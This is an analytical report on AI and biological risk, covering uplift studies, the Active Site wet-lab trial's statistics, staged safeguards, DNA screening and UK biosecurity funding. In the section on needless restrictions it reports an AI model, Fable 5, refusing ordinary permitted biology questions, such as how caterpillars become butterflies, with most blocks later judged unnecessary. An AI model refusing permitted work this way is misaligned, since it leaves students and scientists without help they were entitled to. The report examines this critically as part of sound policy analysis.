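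Two years ago, it was easier to argue that alarm exceeded the evidence. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) asked whether researchers had a sound explanation of how AI would lead to biological harm and a reliable way to test it. They considered whether chatbots might help people find information and plan an attack, and whether specialised biological tools (models trained on data such as DNA and protein sequences) might help people design something harmful.

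Peppin and colleagues found four studies of chatbots. One had students use AI but didn't compare them with people who had only the internet. Neither a RAND study with 45 participants nor an OpenAI study with 100 found a statistically significant uplift. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from its Claude 3 model but didn't give enough detail for outsiders to judge the result. Gryphon Scientific, a contractor, was involved in three of the four studies. All four dealt with information and planning, and Peppin and colleagues knew of no study that connected such help to the later, physical stages of an attack.

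They found no known case in which misuse of biological tools had caused harm. Using the tools well took advanced training, the models often performed worse in practice than in simulations, and the data needed to improve them was expensive and scattered. They concluded that biological harm from AI was "a future risk rather than an immediate threat", but warned that dismissing the danger would be irresponsible. They recommended that researchers study the whole chain of steps from an idea to an attack.

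The review relies too heavily on null results from studies that it acknowledges had limited samples. The small samples were a better reason to say that nobody knew how much chatbots helped than to say, as Peppin and colleagues did, that chatbots did not meaningfully increase the risk.

Several of the authors worked for the AI developers Cohere and Mistral, which have an obvious interest in lighter regulation. But another was Stephen Casper, who later co-wrote *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, which accuses industry of using calls for research to cause delay. A person can consistently think that the evidence is weak and that governments should not wait for it to improve.

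Later findings have made the part about information out of date. Zhang and colleagues showed that novices with AI do far better on written biology problems than novices with the internet alone. According to Hindustan Times, Britain's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that major models could reliably write laboratory procedures for making viruses and bacteria. Anthropic found that its models helped people with PhDs work much faster and write better procedures, although each of those procedures contained an error that would have made the experiment fail.

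Biological tools have improved as well. Earlier in 2026, scientists showed that AI models can design entirely new viruses, according to RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026). Those viruses infect bacteria rather than people. Peppin and colleagues had advised policymakers to concentrate on specialised biological models instead of all general ones, but the two are becoming harder to separate. Richard Moulange, a researcher at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, told Transformer that he expects people to ask AI agents biology questions, and the agents to run the specialised tools and explain the results.

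The review's claims about laboratory work have held up better. The review doubted that help with information would carry over to the physical steps, and the first large trial to check this found no significant uplift. Joe Torres, who helped run the trial, told Hindustan Times that the findings should temper concerns about people with no scientific background. The trial's result is probably the best evidence for those who want experiments before policy.

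### What needless restrictions cost

The main reason to run trials before acting is that false alarms do harm. The clearest recent example is Anthropic's Fable 5. Its safeguards blocked almost all biology questions at launch, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*. The system handed each blocked question to Opus 5, an older and less capable model, which Anthropic calls a "fallback". Some users' sessions stopped in the middle of a task.

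The blocks caught some ordinary questions. In July 2026, users complained that Fable 5 wouldn't explain how a caterpillar becomes a butterfly, according to NDTV Profit's *Claude Fable 5 AI Model Refuses To Explain Caterpillar Metamorphosis Into Butterfly*. Derya Unutmaz, a doctor, posted that the model had refused to list the top ten unanswered questions in cancer research and that he would waste no more time on it.

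In August the company loosened the rules. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the change cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in its own tests, so most of the earlier blocks had been unnecessary by the company's revised standard. The figure is useful, but it doesn't measure harm to science. It counts a student who lost very little by getting a slightly worse answer from Opus 5 the same as a laboratory that could have lost a great deal by giving up on a project.

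Wet-lab trials would not have prevented most of this, because no experiment is needed to show that caterpillars are safe to discuss. Anthropic fixed the problem by spending several weeks rewriting its filter's rules with expert advice, then retraining and testing the filter. It had imposed the blocks after its own assessments found that Fable 5 "could provide significant uplift" to a malicious user, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Updates Claude Fable 5 Biology Safeguards*. The case is a good argument for more precise safeguards but only a limited one for delaying them.

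We could also use trials to learn more about the remaining restrictions. Questions about virology, toxicology and the design of molecules still trigger a fallback, so Fable 5 is unavailable for some professional research and drug development. Blocking a question in these fields might prevent a disaster or delay a medicine. If experts in a trial gained nothing dangerous from the model, Anthropic would have a good reason to allow more of these questions. Meanwhile, the company has set up a biology access programme with the US government, according to its *Made with Fable 5.1*. The programme should make the restrictions less of a problem for researchers who get in.

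Even in a real case, people may be unable to tell whether a block did good or harm. Business Standard's *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* describes one of the five cases that Anthropic disclosed, in which a researcher was planning work on a dangerous virus. Anthropic's filters kept this person away from its most capable models, but the researcher exchanged thousands of messages with weaker ones, which the company estimated gave only limited uplift. Such research can help scientists recognise a strain that might cause a pandemic, but also help someone create one. Readers can't tell from the published account whether the filters hindered a weapons programme or slowed useful science.

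A mistake in a law would take longer to fix than one in a company's filter. Anthropic could change its rules in weeks because it wrote them and could measure what they blocked. A legislature that banned the same answers might need years to correct itself, and companies would have to obey in the meantime. Demanding evidence first therefore makes more sense for rules that are hard to reverse than for a company's temporary safeguards, which it can relax when it has better evidence.

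Supporters of experiments first also worry that if officials keep warning of attacks that don't happen, people may ignore a warning that turns out to be right. This fear is reasonable, but the Fable 5 episode is only weak evidence for it. Constantin says the blocking became a running joke, which shows that users lost patience with a product, not that they stopped believing in the danger or would ignore a public health warning.

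Restrictions can also draw money and attention away from measures that would work better. Peppin and colleagues questioned whether the resources going into AI and biological risk were justified, but they didn't quantify any waste. The argument is still sound in principle, because governments can intervene elsewhere. Checking orders for synthetic DNA, for example, makes an attack harder whether the attacker learned the science from a chatbot or a university. An official dividing a budget between such checks and tighter control of AI models would want to know why novices fail in the laboratory. If they fail even with good advice, the checks deserve more of the money. Controlling the models becomes more urgent if novices fail because the advice is bad, since it is likely to improve.

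## The case for acting in stages while trials run

A government can impose light or reversible restrictions on AI now, while the evidence is weak, and delay heavier ones until a trial supports them. Righetti set out the most detailed plan of this kind in his METR essay of February 2026.

### Two trials a year

Under Righetti's plan, developers would keep scoring every new model on benchmarks, which are quick enough to run before a release. A research team would run a wet-lab trial of several models about twice a year at first, and more often later. The trials would help developers and officials interpret the benchmark scores.

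Suppose a trial finds that a group of models gave novices little help in the laboratory. If the next model scores about the same on the benchmarks, its developer has some reason to think it gives little help too. If it scores much higher, the old trial is a poor guide, and the developer has to treat the model as possibly dangerous until the next trial. If a trial instead finds that the models helped novices a lot, any model with similar or higher scores becomes suspect before anyone tests it in a laboratory.

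All of this assumes that uplift rises with benchmark scores, which would take a long time to confirm at two trials a year. Two years would produce four results, each from different models and participants. Four null results would suggest only that models with those scores gave no large uplift. Still, there has been only one large trial so far, and a second would add a great deal of evidence.

Righetti also suggests a continuous trial for periods when officials need constant evidence. Researchers would keep recruiting participants and observe how they did as new models came out. This would shorten the wait for a result, but with participants spread over more models, researchers would learn less about each one.

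### When to start building safeguards

Righetti distinguishes between when a developer should start building safeguards and when those safeguards must work reliably. He thinks recent filters for questions about weapons probably took teams of software engineers months to develop. A developer that starts only after a trial has found a danger will have to delay its next release or rush out safeguards it has barely tested.

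In an invented example, a filter takes six months to build and test, and a trial that begins in January reports at the end of August. A developer that waits for the report before starting work won't have a working filter until the end of February. A developer that starts building in January will have the filter ready by July and can turn it on as soon as the trial reports. If the trial finds no uplift, the developer will have spent some engineers' time on a filter that it may well need for a later model.

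Building a filter costs the developer money but doesn't turn any scientists away, so a rising benchmark score is enough reason to start. Switching the filter on affects users, so it calls for stronger evidence. Righetti wants developers to think in advance about which trial results would make them switch it on.

He also recommends using safeguards early, which makes the division less clear. Developers can then test them under pressure, hear from customers, and block fewer harmless scientific questions. Anthropic's experience with Fable 5 supports him up to a point. The company had a more precise filter within weeks of users' complaints, but those users faced unnecessary blocks until then. A developer could learn some of this by running a new filter in the background and counting what it would have blocked.

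### Releases that a company can tighten later

The plan applies only when a release is at least partly reversible, meaning the company still controls the model and can tighten its safeguards. Righetti thinks that a few months of higher risk "may be tolerable if the likelihood of misuse is low". He accepts that the plan also fails if the stakes between trials are intolerably high or the next trial is too far off.

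Companies can act fast, as Anthropic did when it withdrew Fable. But a withdrawal only prevents further help, and anyone who already got dangerous advice still has it.

Opponents of waiting could also object that the few months would be closer to a year. Suppose a trial starts every January and July, and each takes as long as Active Site's, which published its results almost eight months after the laboratory work began. The result for a new model would come between almost eight and almost 14 months after launch, depending on how soon the next trial started, and the average wait would be about 11 months. If later teams could report privately to officials within four months of starting, which seems possible for an eight-week trial, the average would fall to about seven.

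A trial also can't show that misuse is unlikely, because it measures what people can do with AI, not how many of them want to hurt anyone. Officials would have to judge intent from intelligence and the record of past attacks. The safeguards that the leading companies strengthened in 2025 provide some protection between trials, so the wait is less dangerous than it would be if developers had built none.

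### Models that nobody can recall

Open-weight models do not meet Righetti's condition at all, and they are not far behind closed models in ability. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. That estimate is based on an index of general ability rather than biology.

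Other estimates are longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at six to seven months for cyber skills in October 2026. *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones and suggests that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If the same correction applied to the four-month figure, the lag would be almost eight months. The table assumes that a trial starts on the day a closed model comes out and takes as long as Active Site's did.

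| Lag of open-weight models | Basis of the estimate | Time an equally able open-weight model is public before the trial result |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | Epoch AI, general ability | Almost 4 months |
| 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI, cyber skills | About 1 to 2 months |
| Almost 8 months | Four-month figure, almost doubled | Little or none |

Real trials start later than that. OpenAI's o3 had been out for ten weeks when Active Site's participants entered the laboratory. By 27 January 2026, three weeks before the trial's results came out, anyone could download Kimi K2.5, which scored 148.2 on Epoch AI's index, compared with 147.3 for o3. The scores are too close to rank the two models, but they suggest that Kimi K2.5 was about as capable as o3. Once released for download, it could not be recalled, so if the trial had found a large uplift, the warning would have come too late to affect that release.

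A faster trial could give a government time to prepare, because a test of today's best closed model gives some idea of what people will be able to download a few months later. To get results before a four-month lag ends, a team would have to begin the trial on the day the model launches and finish its analysis and security review within about two months of the laboratory work, rather than the six months Active Site's team needed.

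Even with good warning, officials may have no authority over the model's developer. Kimi's developer, Moonshot, is Chinese, as are several other makers of leading open-weight models. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* points out that China's more open AI industry is harder to govern through safeguards on models. American or British officials who expect a dangerous open-weight model therefore have to rely heavily on defences outside the model, some of which take years to build.

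### Measures that help whatever a trial finds

Screening DNA orders is the defence the AI industry talks about most. When a customer orders synthetic DNA or RNA, the supplier compares the sequence with databases of dangerous organisms and toxins, checks who the customer is, and decides whether to fill the order. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking the United States to make screening compulsory. As ChinaTalk notes, most of the burden would fall on the companies that make DNA, so the rule would cost AI developers little.

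The American government has since taken a partial step. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes a policy that the White House issued on 5 November 2026. Recipients of federal life sciences funding will have to use certified suppliers for synthetic DNA and the benchtop machines that make it. The suppliers must use screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified, check their customers and report suspicious orders. Recipients who break the rules can lose their funding at once and remain ineligible for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

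It doesn't bind privately funded buyers, and a later administration could revise it. Two bipartisan bills are before Congress, and NTI, a security non-profit, wants lawmakers to merge them into one law that covers every supplier. Britain still relies on guidance, but in its July progress report, *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026), the government promises to decide within 12 months whether to require screening by law. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) also discusses efforts in the European Union and New Zealand, and suggests that US rules on access to the American market could spread screening abroad without a treaty.

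The cost of screening is unclear. Suppliers bear most of it directly, and careful ones have had to compete with firms that skip the checks. The public cost also looks unsettled, since Drew Endy of Stanford University questions whether NIST will get the money for its new duties, according to 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*. A funder can evidently back trials and precautions at the same time, since Sentinel Bio helped pay for the Active Site trial and also works on screening. By 2030 it wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, while legitimate buyers still get their DNA cheaply and easily, according to Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*.

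Disease surveillance helps after prevention has failed. Hospitals usually test for the germs a doctor suspects, so they can miss an unfamiliar one. Metagenomics, which reads all the genetic material in a sample, can find a germ that nobody thought to look for. The UK government reports that 18 National Health Service sites are setting up the method for severe respiratory illness. It reports an average time to diagnosis of seven hours, compared with two or three days for standard tests. In a related programme last winter, the method detected microbes suspected of causing disease in over 90% of about 900 samples. Britain has also set up a system to collect and analyse wastewater from 31 sites.

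For quick diagnoses of individual patients to give a country early warning, doctors must sample the right people and somebody must notice that separate cases are linked. The British figures show that the method works in hospitals, but not how many days of warning it would give in an attack.

Britain supports the 100 Days Mission, an international effort to have vaccines and treatments ready within 100 days of a new threat, and the UK government counts £606 million a year of health research spending towards it. The report also describes what it calls the first vaccine designed entirely by AI, from a team at the University of Cambridge, which is meant to protect against whole families of viruses. If designs like this work in people, the AI that worries biosecurity officials could also help shorten an outbreak.

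These defences need budgets more than new laws. Britain's pandemic strategy of March 2026 is backed by around £1 billion for vaccines, surveillance and testing, and the government has announced another £1.83 billion for a network of biosecurity centres. Both sums cover far more than AI. The Starmer government also promised in its July report to look at options for legislation on biological risks from AI, but it has since left office.

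Of these measures, surveillance and countermeasures are the most clearly useful however much AI helps terrorists, because natural outbreaks will come even if no terrorist ever succeeds. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University made a similar point about the new American policy. According to 王, she called screening necessary but only one tool among many, and wanted more spent on vaccines and hospital readiness for pandemics, whether natural or man-made. Screening helps only if somebody tries to misuse DNA, deliberately or recklessly. But it is still easier to justify before a trial than broad limits on what a model may answer, because it leaves students and scientists free to ask questions.

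### Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab

In October 2026 the British government announced a £165 million National AI Biosecurity Initiative. Of this, £100 million will pay for an AI biosecurity lab and £65 million is for surveillance and countermeasures against priority germs (WAM, *UK to invest £100 mn in 'world first' AI Biosecurity Lab*, 2026).

The companies are adding up to £200 million, though not in cash. OpenAI will provide £100 million in computing and model credits, and Anthropic up to £100 million in credits, model access and technical support, according to the government text carried by The St. Kitts Nevis Observer. Credits pay for the use of a company's own models, so they can't buy laboratory equipment or hire a nurse. They may also cost the companies much less than their stated value.

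The lab will be an independent non-profit that works with Britain's health, animal health and defence science agencies. It will start with detection and countermeasures. The announcement doesn't mention uplift trials, but the lab's mission includes improving the country's ability to "understand" biological threats, which could include running them. Two trials a year at Active Site's price would cost under £3 million, a small part of the lab's public funding.

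There is good reason to run the trials elsewhere, because a lab that depends on OpenAI and Anthropic for credits and access would be badly placed to judge whether their models are dangerous. The AI Security Institute already evaluates models, so Britain could follow a staged plan in which one body builds defences and another measures uplift. So far Britain has announced much more about the defences than about any trials.

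### Whether precautions would ever end

People who want experiments first have reason to distrust staging too, because temporary precautions may become permanent. An official who lifts a safeguard shortly before an attack will take the blame, but if the safeguard stays and delays a medicine by two years, hardly anyone will trace the delay to that official.

Officials will always have an excuse to keep a temporary restriction, because they can dismiss any null result as out of date. That objection is sometimes fair, but if officials always raise it, trials can lead to stricter rules and never to looser ones, and scientists who accepted the restrictions as temporary will have been misled.

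Two recent decisions by Anthropic do little to settle the worry, because neither shows a developer relaxing a safeguard in response to a trial's results. The company kept strengthening its safeguards after the Active Site trial found no significant uplift, which was defensible because newer models had higher benchmark scores. In August it loosened Fable 5's biology rules because it had made its filter more precise.

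One remedy is to let each precaution lapse on a set date unless officials renew it and publish their reasons. The American DNA policy requires a review at least every four years, which would be far too slow for AI. A review after each six-monthly trial would be quick enough, but if a trial ran late, perhaps because the laboratory was short of staff, automatic expiry could remove a protection against mass death. Automatic expiry would suit broad blocks on ordinary biology better. For the narrow set of questions that could help someone cause a pandemic, officials could keep the safeguard in force until they had reviewed the evidence and publicly decided to remove it.

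## What the laboratory trials found and how much a null result proves

The Active Site trial had enough participants to detect the very large effect its designers expected, but it could easily have missed a doubling, which limits how much its result proves.

### How the Active Site trial worked

Active Site recruited adults from the Boston area through universities, social media and community events. Participants could have no more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. All 153 first took a four-hour course on using AI models, which covered writing prompts and dealing with invented answers. An independent statistician then assigned them at random to the AI group or the internet group.

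Hong and colleagues set five tasks. The first was a warm-up in measuring small amounts of liquid, the three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus, and the last was measuring RNA. Participants got a goal for each task but no instructions, so they had to find a method themselves and pick the right materials from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones. During the 39 sessions they could try each task as often as they liked and work on several at once, but they had to succeed at growing cells before starting on the virus.

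The AI group used mid-2025 models, such as OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5, without the safety filters that developers normally add, so the filters weren't the reason AI didn't help more.

Participants knew whether they had AI, which may have affected how hard they tried, but the staff who judged their work did not know who had it. The team lowered one pass mark, for the amount of virus, because it had given participants too little material to reach the original target. It made the change after the laboratory work ended but before learning who was in which group, so it could not have known which group the change would favour.

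The main analysis kept all 153 people, including 25 who left early or missed more than four sessions. Four people in the internet group admitted using AI occasionally, but leaving them out changed none of the conclusions.

### What the two groups achieved

| Task | Succeeded with internet only | Succeeded with internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small amounts of liquid | 78% | 82% |
| Growing cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
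| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The main result, in the last row, rests on five completions without AI and four with it. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the other group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The counts are therefore reasonably compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by more than two and a half. The P value was 0.759, which means that if AI made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to AI about three times in four.

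With so few successes, "one or two lucky participants can swing the result", as Active Site writes in its summary. If two more people in the AI group had succeeded, the ratio would have been 1.18 and AI would have appeared to help slightly.

People who succeeded at one hard task tended to succeed at the others. If success at assembling DNA had been unrelated to success at producing the virus, about two people in each group would have managed both. At least five did in one group and at least four in the other. The numbers are small, but they suggest that Olvera's method of multiplying the probabilities of each step understates a capable person's chances.

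AI seems to have helped most with growing cells. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% in the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the difference was larger (79.7% against 62.5%) and statistically significant (P = 0.025).

There are two reasons to be cautious about that second result. Hong and colleagues tested four tasks separately without correcting for the number of tests. If AI had no effect on any of the tasks, four independent tests would still produce at least one significant result about 19% of the time. The study also used a one-sided test, which can detect only a benefit from AI. A two-sided test, which could also detect AI worsening performance, would roughly double both P values and make the second borderline.

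Even so, the effect on growing cells is probably real. The AI group succeeded about six days sooner and needed fewer attempts, and the two groups lost almost the same number of people to poor attendance. This is evidence against the view that tacit knowledge keeps AI from helping, because growing cells involves skills such as judging by eye whether they are healthy. More than half of those with only the internet also succeeded, which is evidence against the idea that novices need a teacher.

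AI users also got further through the tasks they didn't finish. Hong and colleagues broke four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had the higher completion rate at 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reached a late step was also counted at the earlier ones. A statistical model estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that AI helped people progress. Some participants who didn't finish might have done so with more time, but an eight-week trial can't show how many.

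To get more information from the data, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one model, assuming that AI's effects on different tasks were related and that some participants were more able than others. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The upper limit matches the one in the main result by coincidence. The probability that AI helps at all was 85.5% under this model. For completing the three core tasks together, the estimate was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

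The team chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it is weaker than the main result as a test of whether AI helps. But it gives a better estimate of the likely size of the effect, because it uses everyone's partial success instead of just nine completions. AI probably gave novices modest help with individual tasks, but the trial can't show whether this helped them complete the core tasks.

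### What forecasters had expected

Fewer participants succeeded than forecasters had expected, especially in the AI group. In a companion study, subject experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) forecast that 12% of participants would complete the core tasks with the internet alone and 27% with AI. That would have been about nine people in the internet group, where five succeeded, and 21 in the AI group, where four did.

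The forecasters may have been roughly right about novices without AI, but they were clearly wrong about how well novices would do with it. With only 76 people in the internet group, five successes is within the normal range of chance for a true rate of 12%. Four successes in the AI group is far too few for a true rate of 27%, since the upper end of the 95% interval for that group is about 13%.

The trial's designers were even more optimistic, assuming from pilot work that 18.8% would succeed without AI and 40.4% with it. They were close on growing cells, but they expected 58.5% of the internet group to assemble the DNA, and only 18% did. Hong and colleagues cite research in which forecasters also tended to overestimate effects in social science experiments. Anyone planning another trial should probably run a larger pilot before deciding how many people to recruit.

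According to Righetti's METR essay, several people somewhat lowered their estimates of the current risk after seeing the result. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* found that respondents' forecasts of biological risk fell within a noticeably narrower range after they saw the trial's results and one another's forecasts. The trial's results may explain only part of this narrowing, because people often move towards a group's view once they know it.

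If a future trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed, the same forecasters would associate this with a doubling of the chance of a human-caused outbreak. The risk rises less than the uplift because an outbreak depends on more than laboratory skill. A fivefold uplift is well outside the range of both of the trial's main estimates for mid-2025 models, at least under the trial's conditions.

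### How large an effect the trial could have missed

Active Site recruited enough people to have a 90% chance of detecting the rise in success rate its designers expected, from 18.8% to 40.4%. Because so few people succeeded in either group, the trial had much less power to detect a smaller one. With five successes in the internet group, the AI group would have needed 13 for a significant result. If AI had doubled the odds of success, the expected number would have been only nine or ten.

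Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. (Odds compare successes with failures, so doubling the odds from a rate of 6.6% gives 12.3%, slightly less than doubling the rate.)

A null result from such a trial is still some evidence against a large effect. Suppose someone thought beforehand that AI had either no effect or the effect in the first column below, with equal probability. The last column shows what that person should think after seeing nine successes split five to four.

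| Possible effect of AI | Success rate with AI | Chance the trial would detect it | Probability of this effect after the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles the odds | 12.3% | 36% | About 30% |
| Triples the odds | 17.4% | 73% | About 14% |

The trial should make this person noticeably less worried about a tripling. It also makes a doubling less likely, but a 30% chance is still far too high to dismiss when the possible harm is mass death. Someone who started out more worried would end up more worried than the table shows.

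### What a decisive repeat would take

Suppose a new trial had to detect a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, using the same one-sided 5% test and with an 80% chance of finding the effect if it is real. The standard formula for the number of people in each group gives:

n = (1.645 × √(2 × 0.099 × 0.901) + 0.842 × √(0.066 × 0.934 + 0.132 × 0.868))² ÷ (0.132 − 0.066)² ≈ 250

Here 0.099 is the average of the two success rates, 1.645 comes from the 5% limit and 0.842 from the 80% chance. The trial would need about 500 people in total, a little over three times as many as Active Site had. If every expense rose in proportion to the number of people, the trial would cost about $6 million, but it should cost less because most of the expenses are fixed.

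The number depends heavily on which effect an official wants to detect and on how hard the tasks are.

| Success with internet only | Success with AI | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 6.6% | 21.6% | About 65 |
| 6.6% | 13.2% | About 250 |
| 6.6% | 9.9% | About 860 |
| 20% | 40% | About 65 |

The first row shows a rise of 15 percentage points, Righetti's example of a result with clear implications for policy. A trial of Active Site's size would probably detect a rise that large. Repeating the trial at the same size therefore makes sense if an official wants to know whether newer models have become dramatically more helpful, but it would be much less useful for ruling out that they have doubled a novice's chances.

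The last row suggests that a trial could detect a doubling with far fewer participants if more of them succeeded without AI. Giving them more than eight weeks, or somewhat easier tasks, would raise that success rate. However, easier tasks would be less like the work that worries officials, and by the time a longer trial finished, the models it tested would be even further behind the latest ones.

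The number of participants needed also depends on the significance threshold. A two-sided test at the usual 5% threshold would need about 320 people in each group to detect the doubling from 6.6%, and about 540 at a stricter threshold of 0.5%.

Finding room for 500 novices would also be hard, since Active Site already needed two sessions a day. A team could run several groups through the same laboratory in turn, but the later groups would probably want to use newer models. It could also combine three or four trials of the original size, which would fit Righetti's plan for two a year. The combined result would then be an average over two years of models, which is of limited use if the last model is much better than the first.

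### Whether the task should be easy or hard

The Los Alamos pilot had the opposite problem. Its AI users had ChatGPT o1, an OpenAI model older than those in Active Site's trial. The work took about three days. On the first day, all five people with AI succeeded, as did four of the five without it. On the second day, three of the five AI users succeeded, compared with one of the four people remaining in the other group. Everyone who reached the third day finished.

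Participants who failed could try again, and one more person in each group then succeeded, bringing the totals to four of five with AI and two of five without. Romero-Severson and colleagues, however, report three of five for the group without AI. That difference of one person changes the group's success rate by 20 percentage points, so a trial this small provides little information about the size of an effect.

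The researchers also let experts help participants who got stuck, for example by suggesting another prompt. This got participants through more of the task and showed the team where they had trouble, but it makes the success rates hard to interpret, because people in the internet group may have finished only with an expert's help.

Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that their task was too easy to reveal a difference between the groups. They recommend using a task that few or no people can complete without AI. Active Site's core tasks came close to that standard, and the trial had too few successes to compare. Whether a hard task is better depends on how much AI helps. If AI raised success from 1% to 20%, a hard task would be ideal, because a trial with about 30 people in each group would probably detect the difference. If AI helps more modestly, a trial with a hard task will miss the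 effect.

A compromise is to set a hard overall goal and score people on each part of it separately. Romero-Severson and colleagues want every participant to attempt every part, even after failing an earlier one. Active Site did this only partly, because anyone who couldn't grow cells couldn't try producing the virus. If the researchers had given those people healthy cells, they could have measured AI's effect on virus production among all participants.

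### Why AI did not help more

The AI group sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but some members hardly used AI. Forty percent of the group never uploaded an image, although the models could examine photographs of an experiment. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. Over the weeks, AI users became less convinced that AI was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

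If lack of use were the whole explanation for the null result, heavier users should have done better. Hong and colleagues found no significant link between how much people used the models and whether they succeeded at growing cells, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a substantial link.

Bad advice was probably part of the problem. Torres told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". In the DNA task, AI users submitted their first request for materials sooner than the internet group, but were no quicker to request the right ones.

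Rodriguez, Mak and Admans looked more closely at that task in the November 2026 SecureBio and RAND review, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* They compared participants' conversations with the models against their laboratory notebooks, starting with a decision that requires no practical skill. Before doing any laboratory work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a list of 17 and a suitable way to join them.

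Sixty people in the AI group requested materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as choosing correctly. Only 12 went on to make the correct DNA. If those 56 people knew what to do, the success rate for the hands-on work was 21%, and a lack of practical skill looks like the main obstacle.

But many of the 56 had asked for several pieces of DNA, only some of which were right. Rodriguez and colleagues checked what people used in their last attempt and found that 27 had used a wrong combination and another four had used the wrong method. That left 29 people whose approach could have worked. Twelve of those 29 succeeded, or 41%, about twice the earlier figure.

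This is good evidence that the original count overstated how many people failed because of their hands-on work. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that the 41% is a best case. People who chose the right approach may also have been more careful in the laboratory. If everyone who chose wrongly would have failed even with the right approach, the true success rate among the 60 would be 20%.

Judging people by their last attempt could also push the figure up. Someone might have started with the right pieces, spoiled the work through poor technique and then switched to the wrong pieces out of desperation. In the recount, that failure would count as a bad choice. The researchers also knew the right answer and the trial's outcome when they looked for mistakes, and hindsight can make bad advice seem more decisive than it was.

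The figures of 29 and 56 cover only AI users, so they leave open how the internet group would fare under the same recount. If people without AI chose the wrong pieces just as often, choosing was hard for everyone and the models didn't make it easier. If they chose better, the models may have misled people. The two groups' similar success rates on the whole task, 16% and 18%, don't show which is true.

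Good advice might still have made a large difference. If all 60 people had taken a workable approach and 41% had succeeded, about 25 would have made the DNA instead of 12. But even if that had doubled the number of AI users who completed all the core tasks, from four to eight, eight compared with five in the other group would still have been a null result in a trial this small.

The recount weakens Olvera's reading of the trial, but it doesn't show that practical skill is unimportant. Of the 29 people with a workable approach, 17 still failed to produce the DNA in eight weeks. Some may have received bad advice later, and others may have lacked skill. The best way to find out which would still be the experiment proposed earlier, in which novices receive expert-checked instructions.

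### Whether newer models would do better

Rodriguez and colleagues also tested 2026 models on this kind of problem. The newer models no longer made several of the serious mistakes the mid-2025 models made, and they handled badly written prompts much better. The second improvement may matter more, because beginners often don't know how to ask a good question. Both findings make it more likely that a repeat of the trial would find a larger uplift.

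These tests don't show how much larger, because they measured the models' advice and nobody then followed it in a laboratory. The improvement is also clearest on a decision that a computer can check, so it may be weak evidence of help with physical technique.

As of early November 2026, no wet-lab trial using 2026 models appears to have been published. The closest work is a benchmark, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, which doesn't require anyone to do laboratory work. It has 100 tasks in which an AI agent must interpret raw data from routine experiments, a skill that could help a novice work out why an experiment failed. OpenAI reports improvements from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, along with areas where models still fall short.

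Active Site says it is committed to repeating its trial, and it has published its analysis code.

### What the null result rules out

The trial gives good reason to reject most forecasters' belief that mid-2025 models would help about 15 more novices in every hundred succeed. A standard method gives a 95% interval for the difference that runs from about ten fewer successes per hundred people to about seven more. The trial's designers expected a gain of nearly 22 per hundred, which is even further outside that interval.

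The result is less reassuring when expressed as a ratio. The forecasts of 12% and 27% imply that AI would make success 2.25 times as likely, and the trial's interval extends to 2.62. The trial therefore rules out the predicted number of extra successes but not the predicted ratio. This is possible because the internet group did worse than forecasters expected, so even a 2.25-fold increase would produce fewer extra successes than they predicted.

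For an official worried about many ordinary people gaining these skills, the limit of about seven extra successes per hundred is the more useful figure. It is less reassuring about rare but determined people, because the trial measured an average over 77 volunteers, some of whom barely used the models. A terrorist who spent months learning to use AI well could gain much more than the average without this showing in the trial's result. Hong and colleagues compared volunteers by reasoning ability and earlier experience and found no group that clearly benefited more, but they could make this comparison only for growing cells, and the numbers were small.

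The trial found that AI made no significant difference, but it did not show that novices can't do the work. Nine of them (6%) completed the core tasks, most without AI. Because the tasks were simplified and the laboratory was ready-made, this falls far short of showing that 6% of novices could build a dangerous virus.

Officials now need to know how much today's models help, and the evidence is weakest on that question. The trial's limits on uplift apply to mid-2025 models, and the reanalysis gives a specific reason to expect newer ones to do better. Officials can reasonably cite the trial against claims that chatbots had already turned large numbers of beginners into capable virologists by the summer of 2025, but not as proof that a model released in late 2026 is safe.

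## Whether cheaper tests can stand in for laboratory trials

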